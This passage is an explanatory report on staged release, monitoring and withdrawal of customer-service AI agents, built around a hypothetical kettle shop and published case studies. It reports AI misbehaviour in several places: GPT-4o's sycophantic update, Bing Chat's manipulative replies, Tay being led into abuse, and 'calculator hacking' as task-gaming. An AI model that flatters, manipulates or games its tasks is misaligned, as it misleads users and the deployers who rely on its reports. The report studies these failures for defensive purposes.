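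Epic's history supports testing a system where it will be used. Its first model ranged from useless to fairly good depending on the hospital, so no hospital could have predicted its own results from an average. Shops differ in their products, policies and customers, perhaps more than hospitals do, so an agent that did well at one company still needs a trial at another.

A slow rollout helps only if the company reviews what has gone wrong so far and is prepared to delay the next expansion in response. The Post Office took more than two years to install Horizon in all its branches, and postmasters were complaining for most of that time, so it had both the warnings and the opportunity to stop. Waymo expanded quickly, increasing its weekly rides about 25-fold in two years, and still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

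## How can a company tell that an agent is ready, and release it in stages?

A company that releases an agent slowly needs a safe starting point and a rule for when to stop. It can do most of the work before any customer uses the agent, and the easiest precaution is to give the agent fewer tasks.

### Limiting the tasks

Teams with agents already in use tend to restrict them heavily. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 such teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in service or in a pilot. In 68% of these, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents could read data but not change it, while others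 had to make changes in a sandbox, a separate copy of the real system, where software could check them first. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they started with employees because mistakes do less harm and a colleague can correct them.

Reliability was the teams' biggest problem, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the teams handled it mainly by restricting the agent rather than by improving the model. The sample probably leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and it covers agents of all kinds, only 40% of which served outside customers. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages rest on about 30 answers. The main results leave out projects that never reached a pilot, so they can't show that the restrictions made these agents succeed.

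A deployer still has to decide which tasks to leave out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, proposes a standard way for banks to describe these limits. Hsu is a former head of the US regulator of national banks, and one co-author works for Zendesk, which sells support software. For each agent, a bank would state how much the agent does without a person, in what setting it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to reverse. For example, looking up a transaction changes nothing, a bank can discard a draft, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a released payment is irreversible.

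The kettle shop could start by letting its agent look up orders and explain the returns policy, without connecting it to the payment system. The agent then can't pay out a wrong refund, whatever a customer persuades it to do, but it can still wrongly tell her that she has no right to a refund.

### Thresholds before tests

Hsu and colleagues want the bank to set minimum results, which they call floors, before the test. An agent that misses a safety floor fails, however good its average.

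The order matters because a team that keeps testing will eventually get a good result by luck. Suppose a shop tests its agent on 100 requests and requires no wrong answers. A version that fails 2% of the time still has a 0.98^100, or about 13%, chance of passing. If the team tries five equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. A written threshold therefore guards against lucky passes only if the shop also counts every attempt and keeps some fresh requests for the final test. The threshold also makes it harder for a manager with a deadline to decide afterwards that 2% was acceptable.

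The thresholds should depend on how much harm each error could do. The kettle shop might accept a wrong delivery date in 2% of conversations but a wrong statement about refunds in only one in 1,000, and it might halt the release if the agent ever reveals another customer's order. Stricter limits require more testing. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 3,000 test conversations with no wrong statements about refunds to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Thresholds cover only the kinds of failure the company has anticipated.

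### Simulated customers

A company can run thousands of simulated customers at low cost, and they can expose a broken tool or a misread policy before any real customer is harmed. But they may differ from real customers in ways that change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria work through 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o.

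The agent succeeded 45% of the time with the US participants, close to the 50% it had achieved with simulated customers on the same tasks. But the simulation was less accurate for particular groups of tasks, with errors in both directions. The agent succeeded with people only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation. (Some of this second gap is probably chance, since an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes.) A shop that used simulated customers to choose which tasks to give its agent could easily choose wrongly, even if the average was about right.

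The simulation also overstated how well the agent would serve some customers. The agent succeeded at 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English, but only 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though the AAVE group had just 22 participants. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test with a mix of people to know.

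Test results also depend on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated customer, the agent's success rate on all the shop's tasks ranged from 67% to 76%. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a subtler fault, in which the simulated customer gives her phone number before the agent has asked for it. The test then skips the step it was supposed to check, and the fault is hard to see in the agent's score. A company can look for such faults by having employees play the customer in some of the same tasks, with the same agent and grading. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses this method on 165 τ-bench tasks.

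### Replaying past conversations

A company that has kept its old conversations can test a new agent on real customers' messages instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a conversation from an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies, and the share of bad ones is the forecast for the released model. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

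They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When one of these became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replay had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, so a forecast of ten bad replies per 100,000 could mean anywhere from two to fifty. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The replay was more useful where behaviour had changed a lot, which is when a company most needs a warning.

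The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. For "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the task, the forecast from the replay was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Deployers of support agents should expect this problem, because these agents rely heavily on tools. If the kettle shop replays a refund request from March, its order system will show that an employee has already paid the refund, and the agent will correctly refuse to pay it again. The shop therefore has to restore the records as they were on the day of the request.

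The replay also covers only a single reply. If the new agent asks for a photo of the crack where the old one asked for the order number, nobody knows what the customer would have written next.

### Bing Chat's long conversations

Microsoft tested Bing Chat in several of these ways before it opened the chatbot to the public in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes repeated rounds in which experts tried to provoke harmful replies, stress tests by people without hostile intent, and a program that simulated users while GPT-4 checked the results. Microsoft also released the chatbot in stages, through a waiting list.

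Within days, Microsoft's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing*, 71% of users' ratings in the first week were positive, but Microsoft had found that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or give it an unintended tone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

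Long conversations were rare, which helps explain how average results could be good despite such failures. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post announcing a limit of five exchanges per session, that most users found their answer within five and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If testers' chats had been about as long as users' chats, a set of 100 would have had about a 37% chance of including none with 50 or more messages. But testers can deliberately keep a conversation going, so Scott's remark seems too strong.

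The problem may also have appeared in a smaller trial of an earlier version, a chatbot called Sydney that Microsoft had been testing in India since late 2020. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that Sydney had written those words to him, though Mollman couldn't confirm that the exchange was genuine. Semafor reports that a customer service representative on the forum didn't seem to know what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, said after the public release that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. If the post was genuine, the trial had revealed the problem months before the release, but the evidence never reached the people who could have used it.

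Long conversations probably matter even more in customer service, since a customer who is still writing after 15 messages usually has a problem that the agent hasn't solved. A deployer can test long conversations separately and hand them to a person once they pass a fixed length.

### Drafts that customers don't see

A company can also test an agent on live customer requests, with real orders and current policies, without sending the agent's replies. An employee answers the customer as usual, the agent writes its own reply to the same message, and the company compares the two. But the conversation follows the employee's reply, so the company doesn't learn how the customer would have reacted to the agent's reply, or whether they would have noticed a mistake. The employee may also be wrong, so someone else has to settle disagreements.

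The company can then let employees see the drafts and send the ones they approve. This protects customers only if the employees read the drafts. Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a draft. If reviewers approve almost every draft immediately, the bank should treat the agent as working without approval, even if its settings require it. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting wrong drafts to see how many the reviewers catch, with software that blocks these drafts before they can do harm.

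Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%. If they also reject 14 of 1,000 real drafts as wrong, the agent probably made about 20 mistakes in those drafts, and about six reached customers. The true numbers may be higher, because planted errors can be easier to spot than the agent's own.

### Nubank's five agents

The Nubank study follows agents from tests on past and simulated conversations into live use. All of its authors worked for the bank, which had an interest in a good result. Gupta and colleagues describe five agents: one finds out where a customer's new card is, and the others deal with overdue debts, credit limits, card management and product questions.

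AI judges evaluated the card-delivery agent. Each judge was a language model that read a conversation and answered one question about it, such as whether the agent had collected a complete delivery address. Three of the bank's analysts labelled the same conversations, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' first instructions, written by people, worked badly. The address judge was right 69% of the time, less than the 78% it would have scored by giving the same verdict every time. A program then rewrote the instructions using the analysts' explanations, and accuracy on the four questions with published results rose to between 73% and 89%. The 89% was for the address question and came from a final test of only about 27 conversations.

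The researchers also measured how far different models agreed as judges, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of conversations on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two judges who agree 90% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.8. With the new instructions, kappa for most pairs of models rose from near zero to above 0.7 on the question examined. This means the new instructions were clearer, but models can agree and still be wrong.

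A judge of this quality can compare two versions of an agent, but it detects rare failures poorly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a failure, and the judge classifies both good and bad conversations correctly 73% of the time. It will flag about 15 of the 20 failures, along with about 265 conversations in which nothing went wrong. Someone who reads all 280 will find a failure in about one of every 19, and won't see the five that the judge missed.

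Nubank used the judges to discard weak versions and released the rest to 1% of customer traffic before expanding the release. It tracked the self-service rate, satisfaction, errors and transfers to employees, and compared versions in A/B tests, which give different groups of customers different versions over the same period. It measured satisfaction with the transactional net promoter score, asking customers right after a conversation how likely they were to recommend the service. The score is usually calculated as the percentage of enthusiastic customers minus the percentage of unhappy ones.

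| Agent | Satisfaction compared with expert employees | Change in satisfaction score | Change in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product questions | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

All figures are in percentage points. The large gains in card delivery are measured against a weak first version, which could only search help pages and transfer the customer. Later versions could track the card and order a new one. Versions that the judges rated better also tended to score better with customers, which suggests that the tests before release were worth doing. Changing the model also needed care. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on most of the judges' questions, but it answered without looking up the customer's data until the team explicitly instructed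 it to do so.

The debt agent has to work out instalment plans and talk to people who are behind on a loan. Customers liked it far more than its predecessor, but it stayed almost 24 points below the bank's experts, and it resolved barely more cases without an employee than its predecessor did. The real gap to human service may be larger for all five agents, because employees take over the conversations an agent can't handle, which are probably harder. The bank used the same method for both agents, but customers liked the card delivery agent about as much as the staff and the debt agent far less. Success in card delivery would therefore have been a poor reason to release the debt agent widely.

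The study by Gupta and colleagues is good evidence that careful testing can make an agent more helpful and better liked. However, they don't report how many customers got a harmful answer, and a satisfied customer may still have believed a wrong figure. They also don't report how many conversations each stage contained.

### How much a small stage can reveal

Suppose an agent gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 conversations. The probability that a stage of 1,000 conversations contains no such answer is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the company could review every conversation correctly and still not discover the problem. The table shows how the chance of finding no harmful answer changes with the size of the stage and the share of conversations that someone reads.

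| Conversations in the stage | Customers harmed, on average | Chance of finding nothing if staff read all | Chance of finding nothing if staff read one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero | 0.005% |

Each stage of the release needs a minimum number of conversations as well as a maximum share of customers. At a company with 100,000 conversations a month, 1% of traffic is 1,000 conversations. At a company with 5,000 a month, it is only 50, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that even an error affecting one customer in 50 would not appear in them.

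A/B tests have the same limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version resolves 75% of cases instead of 70%, a company needs about 1,250 conversations with each version. To detect that harmful answers have doubled from one to two in 1,000, it needs about 23,500 with each. A test can therefore be large enough to show that a new agent is more helpful but far too small to show whether it is more dangerous.

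The length and timing of a stage also affect which problems it reveals. A customer whom the agent misinformed about a cancellation fee may not find out until the next bill arrives, so a one-week stage could end before she complains. A stage in March includes no Christmas returns, just as Knight Capital's gradual installation included none of the orders that triggered its fault.

### When to widen

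After a clean stage of n conversations, the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate of harm at about 3/n. If the next stage is k times as large, the number of customers it could plausibly harm is

$$\frac{3}{n} \times kn = 3k$$

Doubling the agent's traffic risks about six harmed customers, and a tenfold increase about 30, regardless of the size of the first stage. If each error costs a customer $40, a tenfold step puts about $1,200 at risk, which many shops would accept and could repay. At $1,000 per error, the same step risks $30,000, and smaller steps make more sense. The calculation assumes that staff read every conversation in the clean stage and recognised every harmful answer. As the stages grow, staff can no longer read everything, and the company has to rely more on automatic alarms.

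A clean result also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Hsu and colleagues would give each reliability profile an expiry date, a month away in their examples, and a list of changes that cancel it sooner and require new tests, such as the vendor installing a new model or the bank adding a more consequential action. The profile would also show whether the bank only described the agent, the bank tested it, or an independent assessor did. They acknowledge that a profile describes one moment and that banks will be tempted to rate themselves favourably. The proposal still needs trials with real agents, so nobody knows yet whether a good profile predicts fewer incidents.

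After 1,000 conversations in which the agent harmed no customers, a company can be fairly confident that this version harms fewer than three customers in 1,000, for the tasks and kinds of customer the stage included. It will probably also know whether the tools work and whether handoffs reach an employee. It can't yet be as confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and for one in 100,000 it would need about 300,000 conversations without harm. Fraudsters may not have tried the agent while only a few customers could use it. Some failures, such as giving a stranger access to someone's account, are unacceptable even at these rates. A small stage can't provide enough evidence to rule them out, so the company has to block them in ordinary software or leave the task to its employees.

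## How can a company monitor an agent in service and withdraw it?

An agent can pass every stage of its release and start failing months later, even if nobody at the company has changed it. The developer may update the model, a supplier may rename a field in the order system, or the agent's access to the policy pages may expire. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, call this silent degradation, because the agent keeps producing replies while it becomes unreliable. They describe an agent that employees without engineering training had built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew.

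Levy and Berger propose that software check a short list of conditions on a schedule, such as whether the agent can reach its sources, whether sample questions bring up current material, whether each tool returns the expected fields, and whether the agent has an owner who is still in the job. A shop could run these checks every morning. The evidence is slight so far. A prototype gave the expected verdict in six scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote the scenarios themselves and don't know how many real failures the method would catch.

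### What to record

When a customer disputes what an agent told her, the deployer must be able to reconstruct the conversation. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, recommend recording the full trajectory, including the model's reasoning and the actions it proposed. Many failures are visible only in that record. For example, an agent may tell a customer that her order is too old for a refund when the trajectory shows that the order lookup timed out and the agent guessed the date.

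The record should also include the version of the model, the instructions, the policy pages and the tools. Without these, a deployer that discovers one wrong answer can't easily list the other customers who talked to the same faulty version. The deployer also has to know what happened to the customer afterwards, such as whether the refund arrived and whether she called again. That information is usually in other systems, so the records of the payment and the phone call should include the number of the original conversation.

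Huo and colleagues advise keeping trajectories for at least as long as the rollout lasts. That period is too short for many customer service errors, because a customer who was told the wrong cancellation fee in January may not cancel until October. A deployer would do better to keep the trajectories until the customer can no longer make a claim, with card numbers and similar details removed.

Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. A wrong decision at step 7 may have no visible effect until step 50. Huo and colleagues report that the best models are still poor at finding the step where a failure began.

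### Which signals to watch

No single signal catches every kind of failure, so a deployer needs several.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact about the same problem | The agent closed a case without solving it | Customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer |
| Reversed decisions | An employee had to correct a refund, a refusal or a cancellation | Mistakes that no employee looked at |
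| Complaints | Harm that the company hadn't thought to look for | Small losses and unnoticed ones |
| Failed handoffs | A customer asked for an employee and never got one | Customers who didn't know they could ask |
| Random samples that people read | Failures that nobody reported, and roughly how common they are | Rare failures |
| Conversations that AI judges flag | Known kinds of failure, across all conversations | Kinds of failure that nobody told the judge to look for |

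AI judges can review every conversation, but their daily totals are a poor way to detect a rise in failures. A judge that is right 73% of the time, as in the Nubank example, flags about 280 of 1,000 conversations if 2% of them contain a failure. If the failure rate doubles to 4%, it flags only about nine more. Chance alone often moves the total by 14 or more, so the increase would go unnoticed. The flags are more useful for choosing which conversations people should read, while random samples give a fairer estimate of the failure rate.

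Software can also flag a problem in the agent's sequence of actions, such as repeating a failed step or calling tools in an unusual order. Huo and colleagues suggest that the company first ask the agent to reflect on its error and try again. This is reasonable after a failed search, but a person should take over once the agent has moved money or cancelled something, because an agent that is wrong about what it has done may do it twice.

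### Averages and severity

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, argue that high average accuracy creates false confidence. Their example is a system with 87% average accuracy that handles routine cases well but fails unpredictably on complex ones, where mistakes are most serious. Routine cases are common, so they dominate the average.

They therefore sort failures by severity, using four levels from a US military safety standard. The last column gives examples for the kettle shop.

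| Level | Meaning | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | The whole process can no longer be trusted | Stop the automated work and escalate at once | The agent shows customers other people's orders |
| 2, critical | The result is materially wrong | A person reviews it before anyone relies on it | The agent refuses a valid refund |
| 3, marginal | The result is worse but usable | Staff check samples from time to time | The agent gives a delivery date that is a day off |
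| 4, negligible | Hardly any effect | Software deals with it, or it waits | The agent greets the customer twice |

Boston and colleagues tested their method on an AI system for auditors, not on customer service. They generated 120 sets of invented company documents and planted one error in each of 100 of them. They also ran the system on a clean version of each of those 100, for 220 runs in total. The system was deliberately immature. One of its components treated every document as an invoice, and another was supposed to compare documents but never received any.

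The monitors produced 10,453 findings. About 96% of them came from the component that treated everything as an invoice, and all of these were level 3. Only 243 findings were level 2, so sorting by severity cut the number that people had to investigate by a factor of 43.

That reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because 220 of the 243 serious findings were the same false alarm, in which the test environment had counted hidden files as missing documents. The researchers had also assigned each monitor's severity level in advance, so a monitor with a low level could never send anything to a person. And the monitors couldn't distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because the system's basic faults masked everything else.

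The failure to find the planted errors is the most useful result. If an agent's connection to the order system is broken, the deployer can't learn much from counting wrong answers until it repairs the connection. The study also supports grouping identical findings, since 220 copies of one alarm need only one investigation. But it covers one system with two known defects, and four of its five authors work for Reins AI. It is still unclear whether the method would find real harm to customers.

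### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a withdrawal in unusual detail. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and by the next day it had reached all users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

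OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model in training. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or refuted their impression. It released the update because of the good test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

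The A/B test probably couldn't have settled the question, because it relied partly on users' ratings and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A support agent that learns from satisfaction scores could have the same problem, since it might raise its scores by promising customers more.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. The episode lasted about five days.

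In a short first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes and calls "relatively thin", OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said that behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability can now block a release even if the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes try new versions on volunteers first, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

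The account doesn't mention any attempt to find users who had acted on the model's advice. Finding them would have been very hard, since OpenAI can't know who quit a job or stopped speaking to a relative after a conversation.

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than a day after releasing it in March 2016. Tay talked to people on Twitter and learned from them, and within hours users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft had tested Tay before the release, but said afterwards that it had overlooked the weakness that a coordinated group of users exploited. A week after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test and had to withdraw it again.

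Support agents have more in common with ChatGPT than with Tay, so a company deploying one should expect to detect problems more slowly and to have more trouble withdrawing it than Microsoft did with Tay. Tay's messages were public, and almost anyone could see that they were unacceptable, while ChatGPT's flattery appeared in private conversations, often with people who enjoyed it. Microsoft could simply switch Tay off because it was an experiment that nobody depended on, but OpenAI needed an earlier version of ChatGPT to return to.

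### Withdrawing an agent step by step

The preparation starts with a threshold. Suppose the kettle shop's employees normally reverse two of the agent's refund decisions a day. The number varies by chance, and the shop wants an alarm that seldom goes off for no reason. If the reversals are independent, the probability of seven or more on a normal day is

$$P(X \ge 7) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{6} \frac{e^{-2}\,2^j}{j!} \approx 0.0045$$

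An alarm set at seven cases a day will therefore go off by mistake about once in seven months. If a fault raises the average to ten a day, the alarm has an 87% chance of going off on the first day. For level 1 failures, the threshold should be a single case.

The alarm has to reach a named person who is allowed to switch the agent off at any time, including weekends, without asking anyone. That person shouldn't be the manager who promised the agent would save money, since she has a reason to wait for more data before switching it off.

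That person needs a separate switch for each function. If the agent mishandles refunds, she can turn off that function and leave parcel tracking on. Separate switches also limit the extra work for staff. Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations a day and employees handle 300 of them. Switching off the whole agent would more than triple their work. If the agent handles 50 refund requests a day, switching off only refunds would leave employees with 350 conversations.

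On 14 April 2026, replies to customers in the US region from Fin, the support agent that Intercom sells, dropped by about 70%. Intercom (2026) reports that its monitoring started an automatic rollback within a minute. The rollback didn't help, because no new code had caused the fault. A database table had reached the highest number it could assign to a new entry, about 2.1 billion. Engineers then used a switch to stop Fin from writing to that table, and by about 12:20, an hour after the failure began, Fin could answer customers again.

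But for the next 40 minutes Fin couldn't hand anyone over to an employee. According to IsDown's *Fin is experiencing issues* (2026), which copied Intercom's live updates, Fin's phone version ended calls with an error message at the point of handoff and produced no reporting data during that time. While Fin was silent, unanswered chats had at least stayed in an inbox where employees could see them, so a customer who needed a person may have been better off before the partial repair. A deployer that buys its agent from a vendor should have its own switch to keep the agent off until handoffs work.

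A week later, Intercom had a different failure, which affected about 8% of its customers (Intercom, 2026). A software change exposed an old fault, and Fin stopped answering some conversations. This time the automatic rollback worked and finished in 12 minutes. The change seemed to have nothing to do with Fin, so nobody identified it as the trigger, and four hours later Intercom released it again with other changes. The failure recurred, but the monitoring that had caught it earlier missed it. Customers reported it after 48 minutes, and Fin took more than two and a half hours to recover fully.

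After a rollback, the company should block the withdrawn version until someone has found the cause of the problem. It should also store each earlier version of the agent along with its tools and policies, because an old version can do damage in a changed system, as happened at Knight Capital. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company needs to know how long the developer will keep the old model available.

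### When the model itself is unavailable

On 3 September 2026, outages at several AI providers might have left a deployer without its agent. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status updates, which record errors across several generations of its models from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, so switching to an older Claude model might not have helped. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* dates the start of Grok's failure to 13:30. At 14:43, a routing error at OpenAI locked some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for about half an hour, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

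Walker (2026) points out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that such outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, traced its failure to a computing centre in Memphis, and Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue". Nobody has shown that the three failures had a common cause.

A deployer can contract with a second model provider in case the first fails. In June 2025 Fin became slow and error-prone for 18 minutes when a model provider failed, and Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025) records that the company switched to another provider. If two providers are each down 1% of the time, independently of each other, both are down at once for only about 53 minutes a year. This estimate does not hold if they depend on the same data centre or network. The second model may also respond differently to the same instructions,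 so the deployer has to test it in advance as carefully as the first.

A second provider might well have been enough in September. The reports about OpenAI name ChatGPT and Codex but not the service through which companies connect their own agents. Pingoru's *Intercom Outage History* (2026) lists a 23-minute failure of Fin in Australia that afternoon, but Intercom's updates don't give the cause, and the timing alone isn't enough to link it to any of the providers.

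The last fallback shouldn't need a language model. A shop can show a plain form that saves the customer's request with the time she sent it, and tell her when an employee will reply. If her right to cancel expires at midnight, the saved time can show that she asked before the deadline, even if the employee reads her request the next day.

### How often do companies withdraw their agents?

Sinch, a Swedish company that sells the infrastructure businesses use to message and call customers, found in a survey that 74% of companies had "rolled back or shut down" an AI agent because of a "governance failure" (Sinch, 2026). It surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in January and February, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, so the results don't cover smaller organisations.

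"Governance failure" is a broad term. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 31% of respondents named exposure of personal data as the leading cause, 22% named invented answers and 16% named problems with auditing the agent. Another 24% reported no such failure. The published figures don't distinguish a 12-minute rollback from a permanent shutdown, or the withdrawal of a single function from the withdrawal of a whole agent.

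It is also unclear which companies the 74% refers to. Sinch's announcement applies it to enterprises in general, but its longer article applies it only to those that had deployed an agent. Only 62% had an agent in service, so if the 74% covers all enterprises, at least 12% of them must have withdrawn an agent and had none running at the time of the survey. Withdrawals were reported by 77% of technical leaders and 69% of business leaders. The rate was 63% in North America and 83% in the Asia-Pacific region.

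Among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature, the rate rose to 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which lets these companies see failures that others miss. That is plausible, and it would mean that a withdrawal is often a sign of good management. But some companies may have built strong safeguards because they had already withdrawn an agent, and companies with many agents have more opportunities to withdraw one.

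Sinch's conclusion that companies need better communications infrastructure deserves more doubt, because Sinch sells that infrastructure. The company calls satisfaction with infrastructure the best predictor of success with AI, but the correlation it reports, 0.52, is with respondents' confidence in their deployment. Sinch also found that confident companies didn't have fewer rollbacks. The survey is reasonable evidence that large companies often withdraw agents, at least briefly, but it provides little evidence of why they do so and none of how many customers were harmed.

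### Making actions reversible

A company can prepare for mistakes when it designs the agent's tools. The simplest measure, which Nubank uses, is to ensure that repeating a request has no further effect.

Spending limits in the payment system cap the loss from unforeseen errors. If the kettle shop limits the agent's refunds to $250 an hour and needs three hours to notice a fault, it can lose at most $750 in that time. It should also set a limit for each customer, or one fraudster could use up the whole hourly allowance. Spending limits don't protect customers from an agent that wrongly refuses to pay.

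A delay before the final step gives the company time to catch an error. A shop can tell a customer that it has accepted her refund and send the money two hours later, after ordinary software has compared the amount with the order. She will hardly notice, because card refunds usually take days. A ticket seller could hold a cancelled seat for an hour before offering it to anyone else. But delaying some requests does harm. When a customer reports a stolen card, the bank should block it immediately and can unblock it later if the agent misunderstood.

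Some tasks change several systems, and no single command can undo all the changes. In the 1980s, database researchers developed the compensating transaction, in which the designer prepares, for each step, another step that cancels its effect. Suppose the agent marks a kettle as returned, books a courier and then fails to issue the refund. The software works backwards, cancelling the courier and reopening the order. A compensating step doesn't always restore the original state. If the courier is already on the way, the shop may owe a fee, and the shop has to send a second email to correct a wrong one. Designers therefore put the steps that are hardest to reverse last, so that they run only after the others have succeeded.

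### A wrong refund rule, from first signal to last repair

Suppose the kettle shop refunds faulty goods for up to 60 days. On Monday morning an employee edits the returns page that the agent reads and types "30" by mistake. The shop gets 50 requests a day for refunds on faulty goods, ten of them for orders between 31 and 60 days old. The agent now politely refuses all ten and links to the page.

The morning check finds nothing wrong because its two questions, about kettles bought 10 and 90 days ago, each have the same correct answer under either rule. Ten customers out of 1,000 are too few to change satisfaction scores much.

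Some of the refused customers insist on speaking to an employee. The employees know the 60-day rule and reverse the refusals. They make two reversals on Monday, as usual, and four on Tuesday. On Wednesday afternoon, the seventh reversal sets off an alarm to Dana, the head of support. She reads the seven trajectories. Five of them quote a 30-day limit and list version 14 of the returns policy. She compares it with version 13 and sees the mistake.

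Dana switches off everything the agent does with refunds and returns, and employees take over those conversations. On Thursday the shop restores version 13 and blocks version 14. It adds a 45-day-old order to the morning check and reruns its refund tests. Then it lets the agent handle a tenth of refund and return requests, and all of them the following week.

By Wednesday evening the agent had refused 30 people, seven of whom got their money because they insisted. To find the other 23, the shop searched its logs for every conversation in which the agent used version 14 of the policy. It found 190, of which 150 were requests for refunds and 40 were from people who only asked how long they had. An employee read them all in nine and a half hours, which cost $285 at $30 an hour. If the logs hadn't included the policy version, she would have had to start from all 3,000 conversations of those three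 days.

On Friday the shop writes to the 23 customers. It explains that the agent gave them the wrong rule, states the correct one, and says it is refunding $45 to each customer's card. They don't have to apply again, because people who gave up once might not bother. The refunds cost the shop $1,035. One customer replies that she paid $20 to have her kettle repaired after the agent refused her, and the shop reimburses that too.

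The 40 who only asked about the time limit are harder to help. The shop emails the 28 whose addresses it has to say that they have 60 days, plus an extra month because of the mistake. It can't identify the other 12, or anyone who read the wrong page without talking to the agent, so it puts a notice on the returns page and gives every recent buyer the extra month.

Two of the 23 refunds fail because the cards have expired. One customer sends new details the same day. The other doesn't reply to email, and an employee reaches her by phone almost three weeks after the mistake. She had thrown the kettle away and hadn't thought of complaining, because the agent had sounded so sure.

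## Who answers for the harm, and what does the law require?

The kettle shop refunded its customers before any of them made a claim. If it hadn't, the woman who threw her kettle away would still have had a right to her $45, because the shop's policy promised refunds for 60 days and the agent's wrong answer didn't change the policy. But she would have had to discover the mistake, ask for the money, and perhaps sue for it.

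### Deployer, vendor and developer

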